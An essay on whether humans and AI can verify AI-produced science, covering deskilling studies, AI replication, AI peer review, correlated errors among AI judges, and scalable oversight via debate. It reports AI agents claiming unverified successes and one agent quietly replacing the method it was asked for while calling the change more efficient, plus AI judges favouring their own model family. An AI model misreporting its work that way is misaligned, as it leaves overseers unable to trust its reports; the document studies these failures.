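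Never-skilling can affect senior people too. An experienced doctor is still a novice with a condition she has hardly ever seen. A senior biologist who uses AI to move into a new field is in much the same position.

People may also stop practising one skill and get better at another. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this restructuring, and describes doctors whose main skill shifts from memorising facts to validating what an AI system produces. A similar shift in science would make people better at checking, unless they could learn to validate work only by doing it themselves.

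### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It covered only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after.

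According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

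The Hospitalist reports that every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. Budzyń's team concluded that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. But some of those centres may have started with three unusually good months, in which case their rates would have dropped anyway.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

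| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the results for the experienced doctors are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the one in the Polish study, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

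The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They cite a finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on, a habit that people could carry into unassisted work and later drop. Most scientists who check AI results by hand will, like the Polish doctors, also be using AI for other work, so even a temporary loss would matter for them.

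Never-skilling may have affected the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study. By the third phase they had about 17 more months of practice than in the first, but their unassisted detection rate, adjusted for differences among patients, had hardly changed. They may already have reached their peak, or AI may have replaced practice that would have improved them. Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group that never used AI, so they can't tell which.

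Two other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura's group in which detection without AI held steady over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained without it. That counts against the advice in *Flight rules for clinical AI* to keep such tools from trainees until they have basic competence. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

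### Pilots who noticed the fault but didn't trace it

Doctors look for adenomas as part of their ordinary work, whether or not a machine has made a mistake. An older study of airline pilots comes closer to testing whether people can catch a machine's faults. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with and without various automatic systems. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours.

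The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact, even though few of them practised flying without automation. They had much more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them. When they navigated with older radio equipment, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and a missed approach without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the radios. The more serious errors occurred when pilots didn't consult their charts or keep track of what they had to do next.

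The researchers then secretly switched off the system that normally warns of failures and made instruments fail. When one altimeter began to give wrong readings, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. But only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 pilots, including all five who hadn't checked, followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A scientist could likewise sense that an AI system's result is odd but accept it anyway because she has lost the habit of testing it against something else.

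Refresher training didn't seem to help. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because they had practised on only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew with less automation, so the pilots may have been just as bad at diagnosing faults at the start of their careers. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does. But it could also mean that some pilots are less attentive in general.

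### Learning with an assistant

Experiments on people learning something new provide stronger evidence, because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells such an assistant.

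According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, so its exact size is unclear. The programmers who used AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code) and narrowest on questions about reading code. Both groups had read plenty of code during the tasks, but the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one. This suggests that people who supervise AI would get better at reading its work but not necessarily at finding what is wrong with it. The evidence is tentative because Shen and Tamkin hadn't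 planned the comparison in advance.

They also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those who had AI by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
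| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The lowest scores came from people who asked the AI to do their checking. Each group is tiny, however, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

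The trial lasted about an hour, and the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could, which probably encouraged some to let the AI do everything. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the results apply to experienced people learning something new as much as to beginners. The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered months later.

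A trial in a Turkish high school found a similar loss over a longer period. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes how Hamsa Bastani and other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania assigned nearly 1,000 students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only textbooks and notes. The students had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks and notes. The version that gave hints prevented most of this loss.

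AI can also make people less willing to keep trying. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was gone they did worse than people who hadn't had it, and gave up more often. Checking also takes persistence, because a reader may find a gap in a long proof only by continuing to work on a difficult passage after failing to understand it. But Liu's participants, like the Turkish students, were solving problems themselves, and neither study measured how well people find mistakes in someone else's work.

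### What a test of scientists would need

None of these studies gave working scientists an AI system's output and counted the errors they found. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz and the failed instruments in the flight simulator come closest. Evidence is scarce even in medicine. The Next Web reports that a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* warned of never-skilling among trainee doctors but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence from medical training.

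The missing test would give papers with planted errors to scientists who trained with AI and scientists who trained without it, and it would have to be large. If those who trained without AI caught 30% of the errors and the others caught 25%, each group would need about 1,250 chances to catch an error for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each scientist read one paper with nine errors, that would take about 140 readers per group, and somewhat more because one reader's successes and failures are related. A test of this size is feasible, since the *BMJ*'s trial of planted errors had about twice as many referees as both groups combined.

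It would be harder to make sure that nobody used AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite a clear warning. The researchers got a clean comparison only after they recorded participants' screens. Choosing the groups would also be difficult, since scientists who trained before AI are older and more experienced, and soon few people will have trained without it.

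### Tools that people learned to live with

Accountants stopped doing raw calculations when they got accounting software, and Shen and Tamkin note that the software let accountants concentrate on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Calculators and statistical packages also took over work that people once had to practise. A biologist who can't calculate a regression by hand can still see that one extreme measurement is distorting the result, because she chooses her own analyses and others have probably criticised her choices.

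These examples show that people can safely give up a skill they don't need for checking. They are less reassuring about AI agents, which also choose the analysis and interpret the result. Another difference is that a calculator follows fixed rules, so its users seldom have to ask whether it has made a mistake. AI tools that give hints, like the Turkish tutor, would leave more of the thinking to the user, but a scientist with a deadline may prefer a tool that gives her the answer.

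Experts still find faults in AI work, as chemists did with the A-Lab's materials and mathematicians did with the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. The Next Web mentions that Ford has been rehiring engineers to correct its AI systems' mistakes. This is good evidence that people have the skill now, but nearly all of these experts learned their trade before AI could do it for them. Bainbridge described the same situation in 1983, when former manual operators were supervising automated plants and the plants were "riding on their skills". She did not expect later generations to have those skills.

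Data on how people use AI reflect the skill they already have, and can't show whether the next generation is acquiring it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this measurement problem the "stock-formation gap".

### Why a profession recovers more slowly than a person

The Norwegian results suggest that a doctor whose attention has slipped may recover it soon after she stops using AI. But if newcomers to a profession have stopped learning to check, the profession can't recover that skill until someone teaches new people.

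Suppose a field has 400 researchers, all able to check its results. Each works for 40 years, so ten retire and ten join every year. Then AI takes over the work that used to train newcomers, so none of those who join can check results. After ten years the field still has 300 people who can. They are its most senior members, whom journals ask for difficult reviews, so hardly anyone notices a problem. After 20 years the number has fallen to 200, and the field restores the old training.

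The number then stays at 200 for another 20 years, because each year's ten new checkers replace ten who retire. It starts to rise only when the people who joined during the lapse begin to retire, and gets back to 400 in year 60, 40 years after the 20-year lapse ended.

These numbers are invented, and a real field could recover faster by hiring more people or retraining those in mid-career. Newcomers can also learn much from textbooks and AI tutors, though not the bench skills that nobody has managed to write down. But the example is optimistic in assuming that 200 checkers can train newcomers as well as 400 could. If the lapse lasted 40 years, everyone who had learned to check the old way would have retired, and the field would have to work out again how to check.

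## Whether AI can check AI

If fewer people can check results, machines might do more of the checking. Cost is unlikely to prevent this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AI reviews for the AAAI-26 conference cost less than $1 a paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a fully AI-written paper at as little as $15.

An AI can check a study by redoing its calculations and comparing the numbers, or by reading the paper and judging it as a referee would. Either check is worth much less if the AI misses the same mistakes as the system that produced the result.

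### Rebuilding an analysis from the paper

Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, built a system that tries to reproduce published tables without the original code. A person supplies the paper, the dataset and the codebook, which explains what each column of the data means. The system then works in a loop:

1. A language model (GPT-5.2 in their test) reads the paper and writes down how the authors made one table or figure, including the variables, the statistical model and the people they left out.
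2. The model matches each variable to columns in the dataset.
3. It writes code, and a separate program runs that code on the data.
4. The model compares the output with the published table, gives the match a score from 0 to 100 and lists the differences.
5. If the score is below 95, the model revises the code and tries again, up to 100 times.

They tried it on a 1996 sociology paper about the kinds of music Americans dislike. The best scores were 74, 63 and 85 for the paper's three tables and 95 for its figure. The four attempts cost about $55 in total. Two students on the team did the same job by hand in about 45 hours, and the team judged the system's results to be about as good as the students'.

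A score of 74 can mean a closer match to the paper than it sounds. In the paper, people with more education tended to dislike fewer genres, with a coefficient of −0.322. The system got −0.332, using 758 people instead of the paper's 787. A reader would draw the same main conclusion from either version.

Some of the failures were informative. The paper doesn't explain how its author identified Hispanic respondents, so the system had to guess, and one early guess left only 37 people in the analysis. A human reader could easily miss a gap like that, but the system has to fill it before it can run the analysis.

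One weakness of the loop is that the model can see the published numbers as it tries up to 100 versions of the analysis and keeps the closest. If the original author had made a coding mistake, the model might reach the same wrong answer through some other odd choice. The students noticed a similar temptation to force their numbers to fit. Kubota and colleagues accept that trial and error can produce a match without following the paper's method. A stricter design would hide the published results until the code was final, as the research packages designed by Liu and colleagues do. It would also leave the scoring to a simple program, because here the model that wrote the code also scored it.

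### Why matching numbers don't make a claim true

Reproducing a paper's numbers shows that its data and method produce them, but the data may still be invented or the method unsuitable. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. A later reanalysis found a spreadsheet error, missing observations and an unusual way of weighting countries. Rerunning the original spreadsheet would have repeated the error and given the published figure. A system that rebuilt the analysis from the paper's text might have exposed the spreadsheet error, but it would have copied any questionable choice the text described.

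Kubota and colleagues also cite an attempt to test findings from 110 papers on business strategy. Many of the results could be reproduced, but they held up much less well in other periods or with other reasonable analyses.

A failure to match a paper's results is ambiguous too, because the fault may lie with the paper, its documentation or the AI system. Somebody has to work out which one is at fault, and AI may not be good at this yet. Kubota and colleagues describe a large experiment by Abel Brodeur's group in which teams led by AI were substantially worse than human teams at finding errors in code and data.

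The materials behind a study often aren't good enough for any checker, human or machine. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles on studies centred on language models, from two software engineering conferences, and tried to reproduce 18 of the studies. Only five were complete enough to run. Two of these could be partly reproduced, and the other three could not be reproduced.

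In studies like these, the language model is the measuring instrument, and a company can change or withdraw it. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), which covers 640 papers, adds that the prompts are often poorly documented and that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Many conferences award badges to papers that share working code, but a badge doesn't guarantee that the code will still run.

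Benchmarks such as CORE-Bench test how well AI agents reproduce published computational studies using the studies' code and data. Scoring can be automatic because the correct outputs are already known. Scores depend partly on what the agents are given. In the test by Liu and colleagues, agents did somewhat better with research packages than with ordinary papers.

### An agent's report on its own work

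A machine check also works only if the machine has done what it reports. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave eight small machine-learning tasks to a group of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents instructed to criticise their own work. The agents reported success on all eight tasks, but Chen could not verify any of these successes.

Chen counted a task as verified if MLflow, a program that records experiments, had a record of a finished run with the required files. If the task specified numerical results, the results also had to fall within an allowed range. He then tested a version that ran this check after every task, and five or six of the eight tasks passed (his tables disagree). A third version also checked beforehand that each task's criteria were specific enough to test. Seven tasks passed, and the system blocked the eighth before it ran.

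The "none of eight" result is less dramatic than it sounds. Recording the work in MLflow was optional for the first group of agents and compulsory for the others, so the first group may have done some of the work without leaving the evidence Chen was looking for. He also ran each version only once, with a model that is now old.

Here too, "verified" means only that a run took place and left the right files. In Chen's example of a training task, the check accepts any error score from 0 to 5, so a badly trained model could pass. An agent could also record an invented number. The check is still worth having because it takes little time and catches the crudest false claims.

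In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report a failure that is harder to catch. They had AI agents attempt four machine-learning projects, and three failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two complex methods, but training was too slow, so it rewrote the program to use a simpler standard method and described the change as more efficient and in line with current research. If an agent checking a published study did this, it would leave a finished run and a full set of files, but of a different study from the one it was meant to check.

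### How many reviews AI writes

Nobody knows exactly how many referees have AI write their reviews, because the estimates depend on detection software. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate from Pangram Labs, which develops such software, that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. That analysis has not been peer-reviewed. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with a new one on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference.

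| Detector | Written by AI | Written by a person, refined by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors estimate that people wrote fewer than half of the reviews without AI. They give different estimates of how many of the rest contain a person's judgement, which is the number that matters most here. A referee who reads a paper, finds its faults and asks AI to tidy the English has still provided a human check, unlike one who pastes the paper into a chatbot and submits its answer.

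AI-assisted reviewing can also affect which papers a conference accepts. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found at least 15.8% of reviews at one ICLR conference were AI-assisted. Their scores were about 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers, and these reviews raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

Some conferences now openly use AI to review papers. AAAI-26 commissioned AI reviews and then surveyed authors, referees and organisers. In 5,834 responses, they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing. The survey shows that people found the reviews helpful, but a helpful review can still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

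### What AI referees find

The best AI systems catch most planted errors. In Litvak's test of 100 errors in ten psychology papers, the best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. When another group planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, the top score was 71.6%. Human referees in the *BMJ*'s trial caught only about a third of the major errors, but the papers and errors were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

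GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch those 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have been correct, since the papers had faults of their own, but Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. An editor would have to sort through about 50 comments per paper to find out.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, kept clean copies for comparison and tested 12 AI reviewers. Most of the reviewers had a false-positive rate below 10% on the clean copies. The table shows the percentage of the astrophysics errors that four of the reviewers caught.

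| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, reading only | 21 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, able to run code and fetch papers | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies. It did best on false claims about other papers because it always retrieves and reads the cited paper. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better, and GPT-5.5 scored 81% overall to Skepthical's 77%.

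The share of errors that AI catches depends heavily on the system. A small model trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews caught fewer than 3% of the errors in either field, even though it was trained on reviews from one of them. It had presumably learned more about what reviews look like than about how to find mistakes. The instructions can matter too. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers just asked for a referee report, and 37% when they gave it detailed directions.

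### Two papers that experts rejected

Planted errors test whether a reviewer can spot a specific fault in an otherwise sound paper. But many papers are weak mainly because the research wasn't worth doing that way, even though no single number is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on this harder kind of judgement. They took the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credit. An author of each original paper then reviewed what the agent wrote.

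Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, but they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in a model's data, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The agents also got mixed advice from AI referees. A reviewing model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

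Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the reviewing model is a good judge, despite its apparent success. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. The human reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Still, a repeat of one project with a different model failed in much the same way.

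AI reviewers can also be too generous. Trehan and Chopra's agents completed only one project, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the resulting paper. One of the paper's three AI referees gave it the top score and found "no significant weaknesses". The other two and the human referee all listed several weaknesses, including narrow scope and missing comparisons.

This kind of judgement is harder to test on a large scale because there is no answer key. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares review scores with ICLR 2026's final decisions. If one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the average human score ranks the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score does so 71% of the time. Combining human and AI reviews raises this to 88%. This suggests that AI reviews add some information, but the people making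 the decisions had access to these reviews, and their decisions are a poor guide to quality. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

### What AI referees favour

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to human ones, whichever company's model did the reviewing. When people compared 15 pairs of papers with especially large score gaps, they preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33%. This suggests that the AI-written papers weren't simply better, though 15 extreme pairs can't show how large the bias usually is.

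Writing style may be part of the reason. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reworded papers without changing their content, and the AI reviews still changed. An author could therefore reword a weak paper until it got a good AI review.

AI judges also favour answers from their own family of models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges from four families and found this bias in all four. A paper written by one company's model therefore has an unfair advantage when a model from the same company reviews it.

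*Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites evidence that AI reviewers also favour elite institutions and well-known authors. Human referees have shown the same preference, so adding a human to a panel of AI reviewers may do little to correct it.

### How shared errors add up

Suppose 200 of a field's results are wrong and an AI checker misses 10% of wrong results. It leaves 20 undetected. If a second checker also misses 10%, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, only two remain undetected.

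If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, more remain. Let q be the fraction that each checker misses and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The fraction that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the probability that both checkers would miss an error if their misses were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation between their misses. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the total is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, so about 13 of 200 wrong results would get past both.

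| Correlation ρ | Wrong results that both checkers miss, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.6 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the second checker misses 64% of the errors that got past the first, even though it misses only 10% of errors overall. Its overall record would greatly overstate how much it adds.

Independence can matter more than accuracy. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors independently would together miss eight of the 200, fewer than the 13 missed by the two better checkers, whose misses have a correlation of 0.6.

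Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem. If each pair of k checkers has correlation ρ, together they provide about as much evidence as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine checkers with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent checkers, and adding more at the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

### How alike the models' errors are

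Those last figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which gave nine AI judges items with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Unlike ρ, which measures how often two checkers fail on the same cases, this figure covers only cases where both fail. It matters when one model marks another's answers, because a disagreement between them warns of a mistake, and there is no disagreement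 when both give the same wrong answer.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. The remaining similarity still grew as models became more capable.

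Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies when they chose the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Together, six leading models provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges would.

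Some of this overlap may arise because certain questions are hard for everyone, in which case human checkers would fail on them too. But the correlation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard each question was for a separate group of models. They don't claim to know the cause.

All these tests used short questions or answers, and checking a paper may be different. Litvak's results are more encouraging, because the 11 systems he tested caught different errors and together found 93 of the 100. If the systems had missed errors independently at the rates he reports, any given error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting past all of them, but seven did. All seven were omissions, so the systems seem to share a blind spot.

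### Ways to make AI checks more independent

Using a checker from a different company should reduce favouritism towards a model's own family, and Litvak found that pooling different systems helped much more than running one model again. But the correlation of 0.42 between companies shows that their models can still make the same mistakes.

Adding less capable models may help more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* added five open models to its panel of six leading ones, which raised the panel's evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger panel didn't always vote more accurately, because weaker models also make more mistakes of their own. Instead of taking a vote, a checking system could investigate any problem that even one checker reported, though this would raise more false alarms.

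A more promising remedy is to replace opinion with a test wherever possible. In the astrophysics papers, letting Claude run code and fetch papers raised the share of numerical errors it caught from 79% to 91%, and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. Proof assistants such as Lean take this approach furthest. But the test must match the claim, and a model that misunderstands a paper may write code that tests the wrong thing. Ding and colleagues found that automated research systems seldom have an outside test. Nine of the systems they examined ran the full research loop on their own, but only one had its results validated externally during the loop, and it predates agents built on language models.

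Planted errors can measure how much a second checker adds. Suppose two checkers read papers containing 1,000 planted errors, and each misses 100. If they miss 10 of the same errors, their misses are uncorrelated, and if they miss 64 of the same errors, the correlation is 0.6. The test should include sound papers too, or a checker could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

The planted errors have to be realistic, which is difficult. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught them right away, and nobody knows how closely his later ones resemble the mistakes in real papers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, AI models planted the errors, and a panel of three AI models, one of which had planted the astrophysics errors, judged whether each reviewer had found them. All three judges initially agreed in 93.5% of cases. That would be strong evidence that they were right if their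 mistakes were independent, but the researchers compared the scoring with a human's on only one paper.

People therefore still need to check the AI checkers' work, including the results they approve. Several AI judges can accept the same false statement, and a person who reviewed only the cases where the judges disagreed would never see these errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this problem by sending the riskiest agreements to be checked against outside evidence.

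A random audit of approved results can find errors that both checkers miss, but slowly. Suppose the field with 200 wrong results also has 800 correct ones, and the two checkers with a correlation of 0.6 approve all 800. They also approve 13 wrong results, so about 1.6% of what they approve is wrong. A human audit of 100 approved results would find no errors about one time in five, even if the auditor never missed one. Planting errors would show much faster how often both checkers miss the same mistake, but only for the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to plant.

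The auditor should also read each paper before seeing the AI's report, to avoid overlooking the same problems the AI did. That takes time, which even people who study AI reviewers can lack. Litvak built his test with Claude's help and spot-checked the results, but he didn't check all 100 errors by hand, and he writes that verification was the bottleneck in his own study too.

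## What scientific checking shows about overseeing superhuman AI

A referee sometimes has to judge a proof she couldn't have written. People supervising a superhuman AI would have this problem with nearly everything it produced. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that would let weaker overseers judge such work.

An overseer's verdicts determine whether people use a piece of work. Companies can also train a model by rewarding it for work that the overseer accepts. If the overseer accepts faulty work during this training, the model learns which faults go unnoticed.

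Science is a good place to test oversight methods because the right answer often becomes known eventually. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest using research problems that people solved too recently for the answers to be in a model's training data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes an "oversight gap", which is closely related to the verification gap. It is the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight people achieve. This gap can persist even where an organisation has the staff and tools, if the work costs too much.

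### A check that costs less than the work

Some checks are so much easier than the work they test that a weak checker can do them. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found one for the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices comes from multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding the 1,000 results. The product has a million entries, so this schoolbook method takes about a billion multiplications.

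Suppose a machine claims that A times B equals C. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ.

If C is right, the lists always match. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about a million multiplications, and each test does this three times. Twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, roughly a seventeenth as many as the schoolbook method.

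A wrong answer can pass one test and fail another. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but suppose the machine returns (5, 5) and (10, 12). Multiplying either the true product or the machine's answer by r = (1, 1) gives (10, 22), so the checker misses the error. With r = (1, 0), the true product gives (4, 10) and the machine's answer gives (5, 10), so the checker rejects the answer.

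A wrong answer passes a test at most half the time. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column 7, and the checker has already chosen every number in r except the seventh. Switching the seventh number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two lists, so the lists can match for at most one of those values. The probability that a wrong answer passes twenty independent tests is therefore at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

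This limit holds however clever or dishonest the machine is, provided it can't predict r. If it could, it could easily construct a wrong product that passed. Like a formal proof, the test checks only the stated claim, not whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

### From random questions to debate

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that she doesn't trust. She picks her questions at random, and each answer limits what the prover can consistently claim next. A prover that starts with a false claim has to support it with more false claims, and will probably end up making one that she can check herself.

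In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second AI system to find the weak point in the first one's argument. The two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps. It divides the calculation into ten parts and gives the result of each. Its opponent picks a part it disputes, and the first debater divides that part into ten again. After six rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it by hand.

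Under idealised assumptions, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. There was much less practical evidence. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reported only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits and presented debate in ordinary language only as a proposal.

The method works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. In a long calculation, it can redo each part. But a dishonest debater might offer an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of them false, and neither debater may be able to find the error. The honest debater may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, but if it has to guess which step is false, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't simply side with whoever objects, because a dishonest debater could raise the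 same objection to a sound argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

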